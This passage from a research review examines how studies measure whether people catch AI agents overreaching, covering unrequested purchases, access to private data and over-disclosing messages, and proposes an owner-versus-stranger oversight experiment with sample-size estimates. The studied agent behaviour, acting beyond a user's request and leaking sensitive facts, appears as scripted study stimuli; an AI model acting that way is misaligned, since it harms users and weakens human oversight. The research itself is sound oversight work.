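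A closer comparison is possible for the people who wrote rules. None of the eight questions matched the airport call, so we cannot score that action by the preference standard, and it is the action for which the task standard is most doubtful. Excluding that call, participants made 168 decisions about overreach, and the reported counts let us sort these decisions by the participants' earlier answers.

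| Earlier answer | Later approved | Later denied |
|---|---|---|
| "Never" | 24 | 32 |
| "Ask me first" or "do it automatically" | 78 | 34 |

Under the task standard, all 102 approvals are misses, and the hit rate is 39%. Under the participants' earlier answers, only 24 approvals are misses. Participants denied 32 of the 56 actions they had ruled out, for a hit rate of 57%. The other 78 approvals are consistent with their earlier answers, because these participants had wanted the assistant to ask first, and they agreed after it asked.

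However, the earlier answers don't provide a clean false-alarm rate. Someone who answers "ask me first" hasn't said whether the action is acceptable and may intend to refuse it, so the 34 denials in the bottom row are not necessarily mistakes.

The two standards can also conflict over required actions. "Never" rules blocked 11 actions that the task required, which counts as failure under the assigned preferences but may be what the participant genuinely wanted. The students in the study by Pochampally and colleagues had a similar complaint about the email to a professor, even when they rated the result as successful.

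### Approving what one had ruled out

The 24 approvals that followed a "never" came from 17 of the 35 people who wrote rules. If their earlier answers were correct, nearly half of them let through something they had said they would never allow. There are at least three possible explanations, and Yan's data don't show which is right.

Participants may not have been paying attention. They spent about nine seconds on each prompt, which is enough to read a sentence but not to think about it for long. The earlier questions also included a prominent reminder that the user hadn't asked for the action, but the prompts did not. The insurance prompt, for example, was only a description of adding $12 travel insurance to the trip, so participants had to remember whether the task included it. Still, they approved 43% of the actions they had ruled out, compared with 70% of the others, so their approvals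 were somewhat related to their earlier answers.

Participants may also have changed their minds. Someone can reject optional purchases in general and then decide that $12 for insurance is reasonable. In that case, the approval matched the participant's current preference, and the answer key was out of date. The stakes were also imaginary, which may have made people more relaxed about their bank transactions than they would be at home.

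Or the question may have recorded the wrong preference. It ended with "Should it purchase it on its own?", so a person could answer "never" and mean that the assistant should never do so *on its own*. Approving the purchase when asked would be consistent with that answer. The page defined "never" as blocking the action without asking, but someone reading quickly could have missed this.

The rules that people wrote are consistent with this reading. In 22 cases, a participant gave the same firm answer to both questions in a category, either "never" twice or "do it automatically" twice. The participant went on to write the matching rule in only 11 of these cases. Some people may have avoided "never" because it would also block useful actions, such as paying for the airport ride. That explanation works less well for private information, where both questions described access that the user hadn't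 requested, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask me first" and only ten chose "never". However, they wrote the rule without knowing what would come up that day, or that every request for private information would be overreach.

At the end of the study, participants reviewed the actions that had gone ahead and marked each as "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". Yan describes this review but does not report the answers, which would narrow down the explanations considerably.

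| Earlier answer | Decision | Final review | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Never" | Approved | "Not what I wanted" | Inattention, or a decision the participant regretted |
| "Never" | Approved | "Fine with it" | A change of mind, or a misleading earlier answer |
| "Ask me first" | Approved | "Not what I wanted" | Inattention, or an objection that formed later |

If participants answered "Not what I wanted" for most of the 24 approvals, it would be fair to call the approvals failures of oversight by the participants' own standard. If they mostly answered "Fine with it", their earlier answers would be a poor standard for judging these actions. The review couldn't distinguish participants who had changed their minds from those who had misunderstood the question, since both would answer "Fine with it".

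People may also say they are fine with an action because they have just approved it. The 15 overreach actions that ran automatically under participants' rules would be a useful check on this, because participants had not approved them individually and so had no recent decision to defend. A larger gap is that the review left out blocked actions, so it can't be used to estimate how often people stopped something they would have been happy with.

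### Disagreement about what a task allows

The task standard has the advantage of being the same for everyone, but people also disagree about what a task allows. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a benchmark of 201 office tasks in which software checks an AI agent's actions against a list of permitted changes. For example, if a user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage, the agent may not also comment on the linked internal ticket. Some users would welcome the comment. The researchers treat their list as a default, not a boundary that is right for everyone, and also report results under more permissive rules.

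*ScopeBench* (2026) reports that five annotators judged whether an agent had stayed within the limits of its assignment in 100 recorded runs and agreed unanimously on only 68. The airport call is therefore not an isolated case. A request rarely states everything it permits, so a researcher who writes a task key has to fill in the rest, much as a researcher with a preference profile does.

One way to deal with this is to keep the annotators' disagreement in the answer key. For *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), 15 annotators labelled 270 cases in which an agent might buy something, marking the most it could do without checking back. Each case received four or five labels. The researchers then scored AI models against every annotator instead of the majority. Annotators were especially divided when a price looked wrong, with 24 labels against buying, 23 for asking first and 15 for buying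 automatically. A majority vote would have reduced this split to a single right answer and marked a model wrong for agreeing with the other annotators.

Scoring against every annotator shows more fairly how an agent would do across many users. It doesn't help with an individual participant who approves the purchase, because that person may belong to any of the three groups.

### Messages that reveal too much

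Zhang and colleagues tried to solve this problem by letting each participant supply the scoring key. Each of the 300 participants wrote a message, such as a Slack update for colleagues, and compared it with an agent's version. Participants then saw a list of the sensitive facts in the agent's message and said how harmful it would be to disclose each one.

A fact counted as harmful if the participant rated it at least "somewhat harmful". The researchers calculated what share of a person's harmful facts appeared in a message. If someone rated two facts as harmful and mentioned one of them in their own draft, that draft disclosed 50%. The agent's version would disclose 100%, because the researchers had selected situations in which the agent included every listed fact.

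On average, participants' own drafts disclosed 15.7% of what they considered harmful. Their final choices disclosed 38.4% if only people who strictly preferred the agent's message count as sending it, and 55.0% if people who said both messages looked good also count. The higher figure fits a tool that sends the agent's message unless the user objects. The lower one is correct only if people who liked both would have sent their own.

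The size of this rise depends heavily on the messages. The agent disclosed everything on the list, so favouring its version was always the worst possible choice for anyone who rated even one fact as harmful. The messages also came from old models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The figures are therefore evidence about what people accept when an agent leaks, but provide little evidence about how much current agents would disclose.

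The survey also didn't let participants edit the agent's message. Someone who noticed the leak but liked the rest of the text might have intended to delete the sentence containing it before sending the message.

The study also has no false-alarm rate, because every agent message that participants saw contained a leak. A person who dislikes all AI writing would have avoided every leak by always choosing their own message. When the researchers grouped participants by behaviour, they found 85 who preferred their own message and gave privacy as a reason before the survey had brought it up. Another 38 preferred their own message and later rated some of the information as harmful, but had chosen their message for other reasons, often because it sounded more like them. Both groups avoided the agent's leak, but only the first group's reasons showed that they had noticed it.

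The choice of standard matters most for participants who liked the agent's message. Of all participants, 144 (48%) preferred it or thought both messages were good. By general privacy norms, all of them accepted a message that revealed too much. But 58 participants who favoured the agent's version rated none of the listed facts as harmful, so their choices count as failures under the general norms but not by their own standard.

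It isn't obvious that they should disappear. In one situation, participants played a therapist posting on Facebook about a patient named Michael. Only half thought it harmful to reveal that Michael had been sober for 180 days, and 32% thought it harmful to say that he had made remarkable progress in his recovery. But the privacy at stake is Michael's, and the participants' own preferences are a poor guide to what he would want. Zhang and colleagues suggest that general norms should take priority when the information is about someone else. Guo and colleagues assigned participants different roles in the same situations and found that who is being discussed can also change what people accept.

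The case for using participants' own ratings is stronger for decisions about their own finances or travel plans. However, ratings collected at the end of the survey may not represent what participants wanted when they made their choice.

### Ratings made after the choice

As mentioned earlier, the temptation to rate a message as harmless after favouring it pulls these ratings down, but the survey also encouraged higher ratings. For the Slack update, it told participants that the information concerned their financial hardship, reminded them that colleagues would read it, and asked how harmful this would be for their privacy. People rarely get such a reminder before sending a message.

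The reminder and a second look at the agent's message clearly had some effect, since the share of participants who mentioned privacy among their concerns about the agent rose from 15.3% to 36.7%. How much the individual harm ratings changed is unknown, because nobody rated the facts beforehand.

A small change in one rating could greatly change a person's score. Someone who favoured the agent's message and rated every fact as neutral would be scored as disclosing 0% of what they considered harmful. If the reminder moved one of those ratings up a single step, to "somewhat harmful", the score would rise to 100%. Many ratings were close to this threshold. The statement that the user had tightened their budget averaged 4.42 on a seven-point scale, where 5 was "somewhat harmful", and exactly half of the participants rated it as harmful.

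People might also want to disclose something they consider somewhat harmful, such as telling colleagues about their money problems. In the situation with the Slack update, participants' own drafts contained 42% of the facts they later rated as harmful. Across all situations, the researchers identified 29 people whose drafts included everything they later rated as harmful. They typed these facts themselves, so they can't have overlooked them in the text. They may not have thought about who would read the message, or they may have thought it was worth the harm.

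Sixty-four people favoured the agent's message but later rated some of its contents as harmful. Their choices are harder to interpret, for the same reasons as Yan's 24 approvals. Some probably missed the leak. Others may have noticed it and preferred the message anyway, or begun to mind only when the survey explained the danger.

Zhang and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that AI should follow people's informed preferences instead of copying what they do without thinking. This is a persuasive goal for agent behavior, but using informed preferences to measure detection is less convincing, because people can be marked down for failing to apply a preference they hadn't formed yet. The rise from 15.7% to as much as 55.0% is good evidence that people accept disclosures they would object to on reflection, but weaker evidence that they failed to spot disclosures that already bothered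 them.

### Permission for unnecessary data

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, reversed this order by raising privacy first. They asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant. Participants answered questions about how much they valued privacy, then 20 questions about which data the assistant could share with tools such as a travel booking service. In five of these 20, the researchers had added data that the tool didn't need. A warning beside every question said that the agent or its tools might collect incorrect or unnecessary data.

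The researchers created the answer key by listing the data each tool needed. Sharing anything else counted as giving too much permission, and withholding something on the list counted as giving too little. Participants also selected the data they thought a task required, so Wu and colleagues could compare the key with participants' beliefs. The table gives the proportion of requests in which participants agreed to share the data, either once or always.

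| | Participant thought it was necessary | Participant thought it was unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary according to the key | 89% | 67% |
| Unnecessary according to the key | 78% | 38% |

When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed the data, they shared it 78% of the time, despite the warning. Many of these decisions were probably factual mistakes. A person who thinks an airline needs their passport number for a domestic flight may share it reluctantly, but would have refused if they had known the airline didn't need it.

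But people also shared 38% of the unnecessary data that they had correctly recognised as unnecessary. Some may have forgotten their earlier judgment or stopped reading carefully, and others may not have minded sharing it. For example, participants gave too much permission in 89% of cases involving the name of their workspace, which few people would worry about sharing. The study can't separate these explanations because it recorded what participants thought a tool needed but not whether they objected to its having the data.

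The key causes the reverse problem for sensitive data. Participants withheld their social security number 46% of the time when a tool needed it, and the key counted these refusals as errors because the task couldn't go ahead without the number. Wu and colleagues think many of these refusals were deliberate. Someone who would rather file their taxes by hand than give an AI agent their social security number has made no mistake by their own standard.

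## Choosing and testing a design

Whether an assigned profile is good enough depends on what a study is for.

| Research question | What an assigned profile can deliver | What it cannot deliver | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well do people check against explicit rules? | Hit and false-alarm rates against a key with few errors | How people apply preferences that nobody wrote down | Assigned profile, with pay for correct decisions |
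| Which of two tools is better? | A ranking for explicit violations | A ranking for tools that work by making people think about what they want | Assigned profile first, then a check with own preferences |
| How often will users be harmed? | A rough idea of how well people check | How often agents go wrong, and how often users mind | Own preferences, with real agents and real consequences |
| How do people handle unclear or changing wishes? | How they deal with a gap in someone else's instructions | The change of mind itself | Own tasks, with preferences recorded more than once |

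An assigned profile is close to the best way to test whether a travel agency's staff will enforce a client's written limits, but it is much less useful for estimating harm. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 2% of them are misaligned, and users miss 40% of those, so eight go through. Cutting the miss rate to 30% would prevent two of the eight. If the miss rate stayed at 40% but 10% of the actions were misaligned, 40 would go through. A study with scripted actions can't determine what share of an agent's actions are misaligned, because the researchers chose that share.

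Changes in what people want are difficult to script. In the first study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, several participants changed their goals after seeing what the agent had found. Some, for instance, added dishes to an order after reading the menu. Researchers could ask people what they want at several points and score each decision against the most recent answer, but the extra questions would also prompt people to think.

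When a study compares tools, it is especially hard to know in advance whether assigned preferences can replace genuine ones, because the tools may rank differently under an assigned profile. Research on AI explanations has faced a similar problem.

### When an artificial task changes which tool looks better

Researchers often test explanations by asking people to predict what an AI will decide. This proxy task is a convenient substitute for the decisions the explanations are meant to support. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether the proxy task gives the same results as a real decision.

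Participants saw 24 plates of food, and an AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar plates as examples or listed the main ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the actual task, 65 other people judged the fat content themselves, with the AI's recommendation and explanation to help them.

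| | Examples | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| Actual task: preferred by | 37% | 63% |
| Actual task: right when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Actual task: right when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preferences reversed between the tasks. The proxy task also gave no sign that examples would help people overrule the AI's mistakes. Each question had only two answers, so we can treat overruling a wrong recommendation as a hit and overruling a correct one as a false alarm. This gives a d′ of about 1.1 with examples and 0.8 with ingredients. However, the proxy task showed no difference in performance rather than favoring the worse explanation, and the people who did it happened to prefer the explanation that was better for catching errors.

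Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who must predict the AI's answer have to study its explanation, while people judging the food themselves can skip it. An assigned profile may direct attention in a similar way. Asking participants to think aloud could also make them unusually attentive. In a third study, 11 people did the actual task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the examples, as in the proxy task. The first two studies of Magentic-UI also asked participants to think aloud.

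A later study of fraud detection, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), found a larger change. Professional analysts reviewed online purchases with no model risk score, with the score alone, or with the score and an explanation of it. Half the purchases were fraudulent, and the researchers measured accuracy. Analysts were less accurate with the score alone than without it, but adding explanations recovered much of the loss.

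*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same three analysts, giving each of them purchases they had not reviewed before. This time 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, as in the analysts' normal work. The analysts could refer doubtful cases to a senior colleague, and the researchers weighted errors by their cost to the merchant. Explanations no longer had a detectable benefit, and they made the analysts slower. Explanations built from random features did about as well as real ones.

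The same decisions can also rank a tool first or last, depending on the measure used. With LIME, one type of explanation, analysts made the most correct decisions (83.2%) but also lost the most revenue (11.6% of what perfect decisions would have earned, against 8.9% with the risk score alone). These differences were not statistically significant. Approving every purchase would have been correct about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were under any condition.

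This is good evidence that a study's design can change its conclusion, but weak evidence about which design feature is responsible. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several features at once, had only three analysts, and introduced the explanations after the other conditions.

*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) provides some evidence on the other side by comparing the effects of explanations on simulated users (learning algorithms) with their effects on people. Seven of the 17 effects found in simulated users also appeared in people, and none reversed. This suggests that an artificial test may often find differences that don't carry over, without often favouring the wrong tool. But the simulation replaced the people and kept the task, whereas assigning people a profile changes the task.

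Researchers still use proxy tasks. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) has participants predict an AI's decisions and defends this as a minimal requirement, since explanations that don't help with prediction are unlikely to help with anything harder. One could defend assigned profiles in the same way. A tool that doesn't help people enforce a written $60 limit probably won't help them enforce one they keep in their heads. But the argument fails for a tool that raises questions whose answers are already in the profile, so a poor result with assigned preferences shouldn't rule out such a tool.

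### An experiment with owners and strangers

None of these experiments varied whose preferences people applied. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to oversee an AI by either their own preferences or someone else's. The closest precedent is the comparison of search queries' owners with strangers. For an agent that books travel, an experiment could work like this:

1. Everyone answers questions about how they like to travel before seeing any AI output, as in the studies by Park and colleagues and Yan.
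2. A few days later, everyone answers some of the same questions again, in the same words.
3. The researchers turn each person's answers into a short profile, using a fixed template. They leave some answers out of the profile but include them in the answer key, so that the key contains unstated preferences.
4. For each profile, software selects bookings from a scripted pool so that every set contains the same number of misaligned actions.
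5. The researchers randomly divide participants into four groups: owners without their written profile, owners with it, unpaid strangers with someone else's profile, and strangers who also earn a bonus for correct decisions.
6. Everyone flags or approves each booking, then reviews the whole set and marks what they would have wanted for themselves.

Some owners can see their written profile. The researchers also give each of these profiles to two strangers, one paid and one unpaid. The owner and the two strangers judge the same actions, and the researchers score all three with the same key. Owners without a written profile judge actions from the same pool, but the researchers score them with each owner's own key, so they can be compared with the other owners only on average.

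Measuring reliability requires repeating identical questions rather than asking similar ones. Among the people who wrote rules in Yan's study, the two earlier answers about a category differed in 66 of 140 cases. These people may have been inconsistent, or had good reasons to treat the two examples differently.

| Comparison | What it isolates | What remains mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Owners with and without the written profile | The reminder | Answering the questions has already reminded both groups |
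| Owners and unpaid strangers, both with the profile | Ownership | Knowledge of unstated preferences, personal stakes and familiarity with the profile |
| Paid and unpaid strangers | Payment | Greater effort and a changed readiness to flag |

Researchers can partly distinguish the components of ownership by analyzing violations of explicit and unstated preferences separately. If owners do better than strangers only on unstated preferences, the likely reason is that they know more. If they also do better on explicit ones, they probably care more or remember the profile better. If paying strangers then brings them up to the owners' level on explicit preferences, motivation is the more likely cause.

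Errors in the key could make strangers appear better than owners at protecting the owners' preferences. A stranger who follows the profile agrees with the key even where both are wrong about the owner. An owner who has changed their mind, or who misread a question, loses points for acting on what they really want. The researchers should repeat the analysis using only preferences that the owner reported the same way twice, although this removes many of the unclear preferences that make oversight difficult.

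Strangers may also do worse because reading a profile is extra work. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), people who compared AI answers from the perspective of an assigned persona called the work difficult and exhausting, and some skimmed the longer answers. On personalised requests, pairs of judges agreed 40% of the time on average, though there were only 15 pairs. A short profile would help. Owners without a profile could read an unrelated page of the same length, so that the reading tires both groups equally.

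Owners who know that a stranger will read their profile may leave out the things they most want to keep private. When Chouldechova and Mease collected search queries, they encouraged people not to submit confidential ones. They also discarded about half the queries in each experiment because either the owner or all the strangers never completed the judgment. Researchers running the travel experiment should expect dropouts too, and assign people to groups only after they answer the repeated questions.

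The trip also needs to matter to owners, so the researchers could give some randomly chosen owners the trip that results from their decisions. Otherwise, owners would judge by their own preferences but with imaginary money, and the experiment could underestimate the effect of ownership.

### How many people it takes

Suppose strangers detect 60% of misaligned actions and owners detect 70%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of finding such a difference (80% power) with a two-sided test that gives a false positive 5% of the time. If every judgment is independent, the number needed in each group is

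n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 356

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% test, 0.84 from the 80% power, and 0.65 is the average of the two detection rates.

Judgments by the same person are not independent, because careful people tend to catch more misaligned actions than careless people do. The intraclass correlation measures how much of the variation in judgments comes from differences between people. If it is 0.2 and each person judges 10 misaligned actions, the required number of judgments rises by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2, or 2.8. That makes 997 judgments, or about 100 people, in each group.

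Only judgments of misaligned actions count towards this total, since acceptable actions don't affect the hit rate. If a tenth of all actions are misaligned, each person has to look at 100 bookings to provide 10 useful judgments. The table shows the alternatives.

| Misaligned actions per person | Total actions per person | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 356 |
| 2 | 20 | 214 |
| 5 | 50 | 129 |
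| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 200 | 86 |

Going from 50 bookings to 100 saves only 29 people per group and doubles everyone's work. Participants who judge 200 bookings may stop paying attention, so 50 is probably the better choice.

Several complications increase the number of people needed. These estimates all assume 10 misaligned actions each:

- **Three comparisons:** dividing the 5% among the reminder, ownership and payment comparisons raises the requirement to about 133 people per group.
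- **A noisy key:** if 40% of actions are misaligned, the key is 85% accurate and both groups have a false-alarm rate of 20%, the ten-point difference shrinks to about eight. Each group then needs about 170 people.
- **Comparing tools:** finding out whether tool A's lead over tool B is ten points larger for owners than for strangers takes four groups of about 200.

Failing to find a difference wouldn't prove that assigned profiles are valid, so the researchers would have to state in advance the largest difference they would accept. Yan set no such margin for required actions and so could not claim that the three permission designs were equivalent on that measure. If owners and strangers have the same detection rate, about 110 people per group would usually be enough to show that the two rates are within ten percentage points.

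The calculation also ignores differences between actions. If the set contains one especially obvious mistake, nearly everyone will catch it, and adding participants won't make the set more typical. So the analysis should allow for differences between actions as well as between people, as Yan's did.

AI models that play the part of participants can't replace people, even if they cost less. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users objected less often when something went wrong, and often rated the agents more favourably. They could help researchers find confusing instructions, but they would be a poor basis for estimating how often people object to an agent's actions.

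### Comprehension checks

A stranger who misunderstands the traveller's profile will make mistakes even with a perfect tool. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment on economic decisions, required participants to answer two short questions correctly before each task. They got both right on the first attempt in 90.7% of cases. The travel experiment could use similar questions, such as whether this traveller would pay $70 extra for a nonstop flight.

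People who answer wrongly should be able to reread the profile and try again, because excluding them would overstate how well strangers perform. A question such as "What color is the sky?", which Buçinca and colleagues used to exclude participants, tests only whether someone is paying attention.

The questions also remind people of the preferences, so owners with a profile should answer them too. Asking them again at the end would help explain the misses. A stranger who remembers the $60 limit but approved the $90 flight probably didn't check the price, while one who forgot the limit may have checked the price and seen nothing wrong.

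### Realistic shares of misaligned actions

The share of misaligned actions in a study affects how readily participants flag actions, so it should be close to what users encounter. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expected little fraud may have done worse when half the purchases were fraudulent. In *Looks Fine to Me*, two thirds of the solutions had defects, which gave participants far more reason for suspicion than a good agent would.

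Even a 10% share of bookings with mistakes may be too high for a current agent booking a simple trip. If a realistic share would require thousands of bookings, researchers could run the experiment at two shares, such as 10% and 30%, and see whether the difference between owners and strangers changes. If it does, they shouldn't assume the result applies to an agent that makes a mistake in one booking out of a hundred.

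### Scores under both keys

Because strangers also answered the questions about travel, researchers can score their decisions against both the owner's key and their own preferences. Suppose a stranger judges 100 bookings. Ten are misaligned by the owner's key and ten by the stranger's own preferences, with four misaligned by both.

| Bookings | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned by both keys | 4 | 4 |
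| Misaligned only by the owner's key | 6 | 2 |
| Misaligned only by the stranger's own key | 6 | 3 |
| Acceptable by both keys | 84 | 9 |

The stranger's hit rate is 60% when scored against the owner's key and 70% when scored against the stranger's own, while the false-alarm rates are almost the same (13% and 12%). This stranger seems to have relied partly on their own taste. One person's results could easily be due to chance, but the same pattern across a group would be evidence of projection.

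Owners' decisions also need two scores, one based on their original answers and one on their final review. Comparing the two would help explain why an owner approved something they had ruled out, which remained unclear for the 24 approvals in Yan's study. The software could also record whether owners opened the page with the relevant detail, to help distinguish those who never looked from those who looked and didn't object.

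A questionnaire could then show whether people who missed many misaligned actions still felt that the agent served them well. The six-item version of Hegemann and colleagues' scale covers whether a system seems to understand what matters to its user and act on it. Its scores measure perceived alignment, so researchers should report them alongside the detection scores without combining the two.
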